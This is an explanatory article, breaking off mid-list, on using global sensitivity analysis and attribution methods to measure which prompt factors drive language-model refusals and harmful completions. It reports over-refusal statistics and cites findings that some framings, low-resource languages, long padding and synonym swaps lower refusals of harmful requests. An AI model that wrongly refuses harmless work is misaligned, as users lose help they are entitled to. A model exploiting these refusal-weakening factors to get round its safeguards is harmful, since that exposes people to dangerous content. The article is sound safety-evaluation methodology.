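# Global sensitivity analysis of which prompt factors drive unsafe model outputs

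## Prompt factors, unsafe outputs and sensitivity analysis

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests. Whether a model declines depends on what the user wants and on the rest of the prompt. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety training produces unnecessary refusals, placed different worked examples ahead of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The model refused to answer this question when the examples included an outright statement of refusal, but explained which command to type when the examples gave only reasons.

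When two prompts make the same request but only one produces an unsafe output, a few minutes of trial and error may show which attribute of the prompt made the difference. Finding out whether that attribute has the same effect for other requests requires a population of prompts and a method for estimating how much each attribute contributes to unsafe outputs. Global sensitivity analysis is a family of such methods.

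The *base request* is the underlying question or task, which stays the same throughout. A *prompt factor* is an attribute of the prompt that the experimenter varies, such as persona, framing, language or context length (how much text the prompt contains). A *level* is one of the values a factor can take, such as Swahili for language. A *cell* is a combination of one level from each factor. Three personas and two languages make six cells, and the experimenter can test the same base request in all six.

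*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested models on routine classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. The study used 15 personas ("a Muslim person", "a woman" and so on) and nine wordings of the instruction, giving 135 combinations for each text. Google's Gemma2-9B almost never refused the offensiveness task without a persona, but refused about 13% of the time with one.

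### Two failures, and why one factor can move both

A *refusal* is a response that declines the request, rightly or wrongly. A *false refusal* declines a harmless request. A *harmful completion* provides the harmful content requested. False refusals and harmful completions are opposite errors, and a test needs harmless prompts to detect the first and harmful prompts to detect the second.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe output on toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe output on 0.3% of toxic ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.3% and 30%. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, did badly on both, at 41% and 12%. Across all 21 models, the two rates were essentially uncorrelated (-0.03).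 A refusal rate alone is therefore a very weak indicator of how safe a model is.

Within a single model, changing one thing about the prompt often changes the rates of both failures, so the earlier result, which compares different models, doesn't show that the failures have separate causes. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts. They put them to Mistral-7B with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it to be careful. The system prompt raised full refusals of the unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5% and of the safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%. For most purposes, the added safety is worth the extra refusals of safe questions.

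Other instructions are less effective. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested one meant to stop models from giving in to harmful nudges. In nine models, it reduced compliance with harmful and helpful nudges by about the same amount. The instruction made the models more resistant to nudges in general, but no better at telling harmful ones from helpful ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model has learned to react to words like "kill" and gives too little weight to the rest of the sentence. If that is right, making such words more or less prominent should shift refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested something close to this on eight fairly small open-weight models. They found the word in each prompt that pushed the model hardest towards refusing and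 replaced it with a milder synonym. Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, and refusals of harmful prompts fell by 8 to 23.

Swapping a word can change the request itself. A separate model checked the rewrites and classified only a third of the harmless ones and 58% of the harmful ones as equivalent to the original requests. Among these, refusals still fell by 5 to 19 points for harmless prompts and 1 to 11 points for harmful ones, so the effect remains but is smaller, especially for harmful prompts. Fewer refusals also did not lead to much more harm, as the harmfulness score of responses to harmful prompts rose by at most 0.04. A response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing dangerous, so an experimenter who cares about harmful completions has to measure them directly.

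Models also react to the content of a request, not only its wording. *TenetBench* (2026) contains pairs of requests set in the same scenario, one that conflicts with a professional code of ethics and one that is legitimate. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of 279 improper requests and 7 of the 279 legitimate ones. The requests in each pair differ in what the user wants, and the model mostly picked up on that difference. Since wording and content both matter, the practical problem is to find out how much of the variation in a model's behaviour comes from each.

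### Where sensitivity analysis comes from

Sensitivity analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with this sort of problem. It developed around simulation models, which are programs that predict things like how waste leaks from an underground store, given inputs such as the permeability of the rock. Nobody knows those inputs exactly. Sensitivity analysis works out how much of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from each one, so engineers know which to measure.

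*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) suggests 1905 as the field's starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for two variables with a nonlinear relationship. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. By the 1950s, researchers widely used factorial designs, in which they vary several factors, each at several levels, and can see their joint effects as well as their separate ones.

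Computers then made it possible to experiment on models instead of in fields and laboratories. In the early 1970s Robert Cukier and co-workers developed a method for chemistry that varied each input at its own frequency and looked for those frequencies in the output. In the 1980s researchers began drawing inputs at random and running the model thousands of times. Max Morris published a screening method in 1991 to identify which inputs deserve attention. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations. The resulting shares, called Sobol indices, are now the standard measure of global sensitivity.

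Global sensitivity analysis is standard but not universal. Tarantola and colleagues counted publications on sensitivity analysis and found that only about a fifth still used global methods. They attribute this partly to the methods' complexity and partly to habit.

### Local and global methods

A *local method* describes a model's behaviour at or near one point. With a simulator, the experimenter sets every input to its best estimate, then changes one slightly and observes the output. With a language model, the point is a single prompt. The experimenter can delete each word in turn and see how the output changes, or use gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Integrated gradients is a well-known version of the gradient approach. Both approaches produce an *attribution*, a score for how much each part of that prompt contributed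 to the output. Local methods are well suited to explaining a single output, such as a strange refusal that a customer has complained about.

A *global method* describes behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. The experimenter decides which personas, languages and framings to include and how often each occurs, varies them all together, and works out how much of the variation in the results is due to each factor.

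Varying prompt factors together matters because of *interactions*, which are effects that factors have jointly but not separately. For example, a model might give harmful completions only when a request is both in Swahili and part of a role-play. An experimenter who starts from a plain English prompt and changes one factor at a time would see no effect from either change, conclude that neither factor matters, and miss the failure. A global method would find it by running some prompts with both changes.

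A global sensitivity result holds only for the population of prompts used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues appended 71,583 different words, one at a time, to 48 harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, and ranked the words by how far each pushed the model's internal state towards refusal on average. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile. When they repeated this with 40 harmless prompts that the same model almost never refused, "bomb" dropped to the 70th percentile. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

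Researchers have begun to use global methods in this field. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' persona study applies a global measure to false refusals. One of its co-authors is Emanuele Borgonovo, whose work brought several such measures into one framework. Across 16 models and three tasks, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. This is consistent with the 13-point jump in Gemma2-9B. Persona can matter a lot in one model on one task and still rank third overall, partly because several of the 16 models hardly refused anything.

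### What the answer is good for

Sensitivity analysis can help safety testers decide which prompts to try, since they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If language accounts for much of the variation in harmful completions and politeness for almost none, they can test more languages and keep politeness at a single level. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prompt Sensitivity Analysis*, a short guide to the technique, gives a medical example in which testers describe the same symptoms in different sentence structures and look for places where a small change in phrasing leads to a dangerous misdiagnosis. According to the guide, such an analysis covers only the variations somebody thought to include.

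Another is repairing training, where different causes call for different repairs. If single words set off refusals, Röttger and colleagues suggest training on contrasting pairs, such as killing a process and killing a person, so that the word alone no longer determines whether the model refuses. But *Refuse without Refusal* traces some false refusals to the form of the responses in the safety-training data, and in that case developers need to rewrite the responses.

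Knowing which prompt factors drive unsafe outputs also shows how far a safety score depends on the prompts used to measure it, which is probably the most neglected use of this knowledge. Al Hasan and Biswas ran Llama-3-8B on harmless prompts from several test sets. Its false refusal rate was 11% on those from OR-Bench, which are written to look dangerous, 4% on those from XSTest, and 3% on those from BOLD, which come from Wikipedia.

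The same goes for claims about whether a model can avoid both failures. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety, found no model with a harmful-compliance score under 15% and a false refusal score under 2%. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas reported scores below 1% on both for Qwen-2.5-7B. The prompts and most of the models were different, so the results don't quite contradict each other, but they do show how poorly such numbers generalize.

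*Brittlebench* (2026) offers a more informative way to report. It splits the variation in a model's test results into parts due to question difficulty, question wording, and chance differences between runs. The simpler version it reports includes some of the chance variation in the wording part, so its figure for wording is an upper bound.

### Why a language model is harder to study than a simulator

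Prompt factors are mostly categories, such as language, with no natural order and no small steps, whereas a simulator's inputs are mostly numbers that an engineer can raise by 1%. Methods that rely on slopes or ranges therefore need adapting. The result also depends heavily on which levels the experimenter picked. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' 15 personas cover gender, race, religion and disability but not age or politics, and persona might have ranked higher or lower with a different 15.

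Many simulators always return the same number for the same inputs, but a language model normally picks each word partly at random, so an identical prompt may get a refusal now and an answer a minute later. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless and borderline prompts that six commercial models had refused once and sent each prompt four more times. For every model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew at least one refusal and at least one reply that was not a refusal. An experimenter who samples only one response for each combination of factors can easily mistake this variation for the effect of a factor. The usual remedy is to take *replicates*, repeated samples of the response to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues took ten or twenty. Turning the randomness off does not always remove the variation. When Röttger and colleagues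 did so, GPT-4 still gave slightly different responses to the same prompts at different times.

Finally, a language model outputs text rather than the numbers a simulator produces. A *judge*, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, has to turn each response into an *outcome*, such as refused or not refused, and judges make mistakes. One rule that Röttger and colleagues tried counted any response beginning with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the rule marked its helpful answer as a refusal.

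## Choosing the factors, their levels and the outcome

Before running any prompts, an experimenter has to turn factors like "framing" and "persona" into prompt text. This means writing out the levels of each factor and choosing a neutral *baseline* to compare them with. It also means checking what else changes with the level, since it is nearly impossible to change only one attribute of a prompt.

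### Framing

Framing is the setting or reason that comes with a request, such as a lesson, a novel or a political campaign. The natural baseline is the request with no framing.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to write misleading rebuttals to 80 claims, for example by attacking the person who made the claim. Some prompts made the request plainly. Others added that the user was running a political campaign, or cast the model as a debate coach writing examples for students. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of the plain requests, 100% of those with the campaign framing, and 0% of those with the coach framing.

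The coach prompts combined an educational purpose with a role for the model and a request for a different kind of output, so the purpose alone may not explain the drop in refusals. Kanke attributes the drop to the structure of the request as a whole. To find out which part matters, an experimenter could split the framing into smaller factors, such as role (coach or none) and purpose (teaching or none), and run all four combinations.

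*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how to hold content constant while varying its presentation. It gave a model the same eight harmful answers word for word, either as earlier replies in a conversation or as a document from somebody else. The rate at which the model then misbehaved on unrelated questions differed by 30 to 32 percentage points between the two versions. A further experiment matched the lengths of the contexts to rule out the amount of text as an explanation.

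### Persona

A persona can belong to the user ("I am a nurse") or to the model ("You are a nurse"), and the experimenter should treat these as different factors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used neither. In their logic task, the persona prompts asked how "a Muslim person", for example, would label a pair of sentences, while the persona-free prompts asked only for the label. Adding a persona therefore also turned a classification task into a question about what members of a group think, and a model may decline to answer because of that change rather than the persona itself.

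Comparing one persona with another avoids this problem, because all 15 personas appeared in the same sentences. Average refusal rates still ranged from 4% for "an able-bodied person" to 15% for "a Black person", so the choice of persona does seem to affect refusal.

A persona also makes the prompt longer. A good control is an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "I live in a medium-sized town". Comparing prompts that contain this sentence with prompts that have no added sentence will show whether an extra sentence has an effect by itself.

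A persona's wording can also overlap with the outcome. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on models, giving some of them a one-sentence persona with high or low agreeableness. It acknowledges that the wording of these personas overlaps with several of the behaviours it measured. If a persona sentence describes somebody who goes along with others, and the outcome is whether the model goes along with others, an effect may only show that the model follows instructions. A safety tester would have the same problem with a persona "who never breaks the rules".

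### Language

English is a convenient baseline because most test sets are originally written in it, but it is not necessarily the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English.

The MultiJail test set contains 315 prompts in each language. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 of the translations and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. One had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", a harmless request. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier a particular prompt became in another language. Bad translations mostly produce a few extreme results, and are worth finding and fixing.

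A correct translation can still change the request. The native speakers also reviewed 30 flawless translations where the models' behaviour had shifted unusually far. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, and in five of these the prompt seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. How much a translation changes the request probably depends on the type of harm. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Translation?* that some harms remain almost unchanged in translation, while others are distorted or disappear.

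There are several ways to check translations:

- Translate them back into English and compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this for 11 languages. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity of meaning and the others scored 82 to 91. Yoruba was also where Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests, against 2% in English. Translation errors can hardly account for a gap that large, but they may account for some of it.
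- Ask judges about specific properties. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two models checked whether each translated request kept the same action, target and constraints. Between 86.5% and 100% passed, depending on the judge and the language. The study also tried a second translator to see whether the results changed.
- Give translators rules about tone. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, told them to preserve intent, tone and the framing of the harm, and to write in a neutral or formal register unless the context demanded something else. These rules can conflict, since a formal translation of a casual English prompt does not preserve its tone.

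Translation also changes the number of *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model processes. The same sentence usually takes more tokens in Swahili or Bengali than in English, so varying the language slightly changes the context length too.

### Context length

Experimenters vary context length by adding *padding*, which is text unrelated to the request. The baseline has no padding. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents (models that use tools such as web search to carry out a job).

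Padding added to lengthen a prompt can also change how far the request is from the point where the model starts writing. Placing 100,000 tokens after the request puts it far from that point, while placing them before the request leaves it right next to that point. In the two models for which Hadeliya and colleagues compared positions, performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the padding came after the task. An experimenter who wants to study length should therefore keep the position fixed or make it a separate factor.

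The content of the padding can matter too. Hadeliya and colleagues used random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. They were concerned that the related articles might themselves trigger refusals, since the padding for a disinformation task, for example, included an article on propaganda. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded a multiple-choice test with several kinds of irrelevant text. The padding hardly affected the results of Google's Gemini models, but some other models did much worse when it was English prose. A study that uses only one padding text can't separate the effect of length from the effect of that text.

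### Several wordings for each level

The same goes for every factor. If the persona "nurse" appears in only one sentence, the experiment can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of that sentence's wording. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models and found that, in most configurations, incidental features of the prompt shifted the answers more than the persona did.

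The wordings must be versions of the same level. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires rewordings to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. By this standard, the nine "wordings" in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study mix two factors, because they combine three phrasings with three answer formats. In one format the model could answer freely, and in the other two it was told to give only a label.

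Although wording ranked last in the study, the answer format, which was part of wording, largely determined whether Gemma2-9B refused. On the offensiveness task, the model refused 40% of the time when it could answer freely, and these refusals account for nearly all of its 13% overall refusal rate.

Each wording normally belongs to only one level, because a sentence that introduces a nurse can't also introduce a teacher, so wordings are *nested* within levels. *Brittlebench* likewise nests its rewordings within test questions. The experimenter can write three or more wordings for each level and pick one at random for each prompt.

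Many experimenters have a language model write the wordings, but it tends to change more than they asked for. *RATE* (2024), a study of models that score responses during training, reduces this problem by rewriting each text twice. If the attribute is politeness, the language model first makes a polite text rude, then makes the rude version polite again. The experimenter compares these two rewrites and ignores the original. Both have been through the language model, so side effects such as tidier grammar should largely cancel out.

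The judge's instructions also need several wordings. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one model's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt.

### Base requests as a sample

Experimenters usually care about a whole class of requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but test only a sample. If they analyse the results as though no other requests existed, they will be too confident. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies his point to tests of language models.

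Suppose a persona makes a model refuse one of ten base requests that it otherwise answers, and has no effect on the other nine. The refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points. Sampling a thousand responses to each request would confirm the figure for these ten requests, but another ten might include three that react to the persona, or none. The standard error across requests is 10 points, as large as the estimate itself. With 100 requests, of which ten react, the estimate is still 10 points but the standard error falls to 3.

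The remedy is to treat the base request as a *random factor*, one whose levels are a sample from a larger pool. The experimenter then models each result as a sum:

outcome = overall average + effect of the cell + effect of the base request + interaction between cell and request + effect of the wording + chance variation between replicates

According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), an analysis that leaves out a term attributes that term's variation to the other terms, which then look more important than they are.

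The choice of the pool of base requests affects how important the base request seems. In *DeflectBench*, where every prompt asked for a misleading rebuttal, the average refusal rate differed by only 11 points between the most and least refused of the 80 claims. A pool that ranged from rude jokes to nerve agents would probably give a much larger spread.

It also helps to read the requests first. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had a model rate the 315 prompts in MultiJail, which are all meant to be harmful, and it classified 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of those asked how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card.

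### Impossible combinations and correlated factors

Some levels of different factors contradict each other. For example, a sixteen-year-old persona can't be paired with a framing that mentions twenty years as a surgeon. If the experimenter drops these combinations, persona and framing are no longer independent, so the standard formulas for dividing up the variance, which assume independent factors, no longer apply directly. The experimenter also can't estimate the interaction in the missing combinations.

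The best solution is usually to rewrite the levels so that every combination makes sense, for instance by keeping the user's job out of the framing. Otherwise, the experimenter can merge the two factors into one whose levels are the pairs that make sense, but can then no longer separate their effects.

Sometimes two attributes vary together only because of how the experimenter wrote the prompts. *DeflectBench* named a fictional opponent, Jordan Ivanov, in the prompts that asked for a personal attack, but not in those that asked for a change of subject. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused personal attacks far more often under the plain framing. Kanke acknowledges that the named target may be part of the reason. Naming Ivanov in every prompt would have shown whether it was.

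Other factors are correlated in real use. Role-play prompts, for example, tend to be longer than plain questions. An experimenter can separate the effects of role-play and length by writing short role-plays and long plain prompts, but the experiment then includes prompts that few people would send. If the experiment keeps the correlation, some of the variation in the outcome is due to both factors, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. If every long prompt is a role-play, no analysis can separate the two effects.

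### Which population of prompts?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack's success rate means little until the researcher has specified what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and under what conditions the attack takes place. Comparing two rates with different specifications is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The same applies to a ranking of prompt factors, but there the distribution must also cover the factors' levels.

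There are three obvious ways to weight the levels:

- **Equal weights.** These suit the question of which factors can change the model's behaviour at all. Adding four more European languages reduces the weight of Swahili, however.
- **Weights from observed use.** These suit the question of which factors account for the refusals that users actually get. If nearly all users write in English, language will account for little, however badly the model behaves in Swahili.
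- **Weights from suspected misuse.** These suit the question of which factors a defender should worry about. They are the hardest to obtain, because attackers don't publish their prompts and will switch to whatever works.

The weight given to each level can change the ranking of the factors, and even the direction of an effect. This has happened in political science experiments where voters choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned attributes. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that nearly 90% of such studies gave every level equal weight. They reanalysed one that had found no effect of gender on support for candidates for Congress. When they weighted the invented candidates to resemble real members of Congress, being a woman reduced support for Republican candidates and increased it for Democratic ones.

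Ideally, weights from observed use would reflect how often whole combinations occur. An experimenter who knows only how common each language and each persona is separately can draw them independently, but de la Cuesta and colleagues show that this is safe only if no three or more factors interact. The experimenter can also run the experiment with equal weights and apply other weights afterwards. This gives less precise estimates, but one set of responses can then answer all three questions, and it is probably the best choice for most safety work.

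### What to record

The simplest outcome is binary, recording only whether the model refused. This is easy to score and understand, but it counts every response that isn't a refusal as plain compliance. In one of Kanke's framings, the model could choose which kind of misleading rebuttal to write. Claude refused less than 1% of these requests, but 76% of its responses included disclaimers substantial enough to undercut the rebuttal. Under the coach framing, where refusals nearly vanished, all four models usually named the trick they were using.

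A *graded harm score* measures how much of the harmful content or action the response provides. Hadeliya and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 1 according to how much of a task they completed. An agent that ran a few searches and then refused counted as a refusal but could still get a partial score. Such scores also fall when a model becomes less competent. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, so its low harm score at that length is not evidence that it was safe. Running harmless versions of the same tasks will show whether competence has dropped.

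Many studies convert a graded score to a binary one for the analysis, and they need to state the cut-off. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had a judge rate responses from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and counted 4 and above as safe. They dropped the finer grades because most responses were at the extremes and the binary score gave the same rankings.

The third option uses the model's own probabilities. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Wang and colleagues listed the tokens that typically begin a refusal and added up their probabilities at the start of the response. If the total is P, the score is the log-odds of refusal:

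score = log(P / (1 − P))

A P of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. The score roughly doubles between 0.9 and 0.99, a difference that someone who sampled ten responses could easily miss. It also needs only one run per prompt, since there is no sampling. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) used a similar probability-based score for correct answers to "3+2=" and ran 8,192 combinations of instructions and examples once each. The method requires access to the probabilities, which open-weight models provide and many commercial ones do not.

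The first token may have little to do with the rest of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B in English, Wang and colleagues' list contains only the token "I", which begins "I can't help with that" but also "I'd be happy to explain". A response may also open with "That sounds like a difficult situation" and decline two sentences later. The list differs between languages, so a score of 2 may not mean the same thing in Korean as in English. Wang and colleagues used the score to select prompts and to find the pattern inside the model that produces refusals, but they measured compliance with a classifier that read the responses.

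Rules based on the opening words have the same weakness, as the reply about the dead hamster showed. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any response beginning with "No," as a refusal, although some of their prompts were yes-or-no questions. First-token scores are useful for screening many prompts on an open model, but an experimenter should check on a sample that they rank prompts in roughly the same order as scores based on the full responses.

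### A complete specification

Here is how these decisions might look for a study of harmful completions, with the baseline first in each list.

| Factor | Levels | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (5) | Neutral ("I have a question"); for a lesson; for a scene in a novel; to prevent the harm; stated wish to cause harm | One sentence, directly before the request; no mention of the user's job or age |
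| Persona of the user (6) | None; lives in a medium-sized town; schoolteacher; nurse; police officer; sixteen-year-old | One sentence at the start of the user's message, except for "none" |
| Language (5) | English; Spanish; Chinese; Bengali; Swahili | The whole prompt is in one language, including the padding |
| Context length (4) | No padding; 1,000 tokens; 10,000 tokens; 100,000 tokens | Unrelated fiction, always before the user's message; the tested model's own tokenizer supplies the count |

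This makes 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 600 cells, all of them possible.

- **Base requests:** 100, drawn at random from a larger pool of harmful requests after a reader has removed the harmless ones. A study of false refusals would use 100 harmless requests and leave out the stated wish to cause harm.
- **Wordings:** three for each framing and each persona except "none", and five different padding texts. Native speakers check the translations.
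- **Population:** every cell has a weight of 1/600. A second analysis applies weights from observed use to the same responses.
- **Outcomes:** a harm score from 0 to 1 for the full response, and separately whether the model refused. For open-weight models, the log-odds of refusal is an extra.
- **Checks:** the token count of every prompt, to see whether length explains an apparent effect of language, and a set of harmless tasks at each length, to see whether the model can still do anything useful.

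Pairing every base request with every cell would give 60,000 prompts, before replicates. The experimenter can run a random selection instead, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did when they tested each text with ten random combinations of persona and wording.

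## Attributing a refusal to the words of a single prompt

When a model refuses a prompt, an attribution method scores each token in the prompt by its contribution to the refusal. Adding up the scores of the tokens that express a factor, such as those in the sentence "I am a nurse", gives a score for that factor.

### Choosing the target

Most attribution methods need a *target*, a single number for the scores to explain. This can be the log-odds of refusal. Another common choice is the difference between two *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used logit("Sorry") − logit("Okay"), which is higher when the model is more likely to refuse. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

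Targets like these correspond only roughly to refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its response with "I can't" as its target. About 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 responses began this way. But in a random pair of one refused and one answered prompt, the log-probability was higher for the refused prompt only 76% of the time.

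Using more openings should help. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) combined eight typical first tokens of refusals and eight of compliant answers. It also repeated its analysis of the model's internals with 16 pairs of randomly chosen token lists. If random lists give equally strong results, the results are not specific to refusal. Anyone attributing a refusal to words could run the same control.

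### Gradients

A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The gradient contains a slope for each number, which is how fast the target would rise if that number rose slightly. One forward pass computes the target, and one backward pass computes all the slopes.

Each token now has 4,096 slopes, and the experimenter needs one score. With the plain gradient, the usual solution is to take the overall size of the slopes, which measures how sensitive the target is to the token but not in which direction. *Gradient times input* keeps the direction. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

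score of token i = Σ over d of x(i,d) × ∂f/∂x(i,d)

Here f is the target and x(i,d) is the d-th number in the embedding of token i.

The last step is to add up the scores of the tokens that express the factor. For example, in the prompt "I am a nurse. How do I kill a fever?", the first sentence expresses the persona. If its scores are −0.1 for "I", 0 for "am", 0 for "a", −0.6 for "nurse" and −0.1 for the full stop, the persona's score is −0.8, which means it pushes the model away from refusing. The sum must keep the signs, because adding absolute values would tend to give long sentences high scores just for containing more tokens.

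Gradients can mislead when the target is *saturated*, meaning it is so close to its maximum that it hardly responds to anything. Suppose the target is the probability of refusal, p, which depends on an internal score z through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.001 when p = 0.999. A word could therefore be wholly responsible for a near-certain refusal and still have a tiny gradient.

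Using the log-odds as the target removes this flattening, because the log-odds is z. But the same flattening can happen inside the network, where changing the target doesn't help.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. The experimenter picks a *baseline*, such as a prompt made of padding tokens, and moves in a straight line from its embeddings to those of the real prompt. The score is:

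score of token i = Σ over d of (x(i,d) − b(i,d)) × average slope along the line

where b(i,d) is the matching number in the baseline. A computer approximates the average with a limited number of steps. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used 50 steps, while Yang and colleagues used five in a search for the model components behind refusals.

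With exact averages, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the target's values for the prompt and the baseline, a property called *completeness*. This provides a check on the arithmetic, since scores that don't add up to that difference mean the experimenter used too few steps.

A small example shows what integrated gradients fixes and what it hides. Let f = x1·x2, where each input is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 only if both words are present. The slope for x1 is x2, and the slope for x2 is x1. At the start, (0,0), both slopes are zero, so neither word appears to matter. At the end, (1,1), both slopes are 1, and gradient times input gives each word a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1.

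For f = x1·x2, integrated gradients follows the line from (0,0) to (1,1). Both inputs equal α on this line, so both slopes equal α, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is one half. Each word therefore gets a half, and the total is correct. But the function (x1 + x2)/2 also gives each word a half, even though each word there adds a half on its own, while in f neither word has any effect without the other. Someone who saw only the two halves might expect removing one word from f to halve the output, but it would reduce the output to zero.

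### Deleting words, and Shapley values

A more direct method is *ablation*, which means deleting a word and measuring how much the target falls. A common variant replaces the word with a neutral mask token to keep the other words in position.

Masking each token of an L-token prompt in turn takes L + 1 forward passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took a refusal the model had already written and measured how much the probability of its text rose or fell when they masked each word of the request. This measure covers the whole refusal, so it doesn't rely only on the first token.

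They kept the model's reasoning fixed while they masked the request, which saves compute but misses any effect that passes through the reasoning. If the word "exploit" led the model to write that the request was dangerous, that sentence remains after "exploit" is masked. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing scores back through each step of the reasoning to the prompt. On two sets of test questions, this did better than ignoring the intermediate steps in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

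Deleting one word at a time fails to identify the words that cause a refusal when each is enough on its own. If "bomb" and "explosives" are two such words in a prompt, the model still refuses after either one is deleted, so both score zero.

*Shapley values*, from game theory, avoid this by considering every order in which the words could be added to an empty prompt. A word's score is the average change in the target when it is added. In the example with "bomb" and "explosives", whichever word is added first causes the refusal, and each is first in half of the orders, so each scores one half. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values, in 2017.

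The table below compares the methods on three functions, each equal to 0 when both words are absent and 1 when both are present. The two words get the same score in every case, so the table lists it once.

| | Both words needed: x1·x2 | Either is enough: x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | Separate effects: (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0,0) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient times input at (1,1) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
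| Deletion from (1,1) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give scores that add up correctly but don't distinguish the three functions. Deletion scores do distinguish them, although they add up to 2, 0 and 1. Deleting words is therefore worthwhile even after computing the other scores, and suspicious words are worth deleting in pairs as well as singly.

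Computing exact Shapley values requires running the target model on every subset of the prompt's tokens. A 20-token prompt has 2^20 subsets, or about a million, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them. If the experimenter cares about factors, it is simpler to treat all the words of each factor as one block. A prompt with four factors then has only 16 subsets, and the experimenter can run them all.

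### Methods that need only the model's responses

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, developed *distribution-based sensitivity analysis* for models that provide only their responses. It works like this:

1. Sample a number of responses to the original prompt. Their code takes 40.
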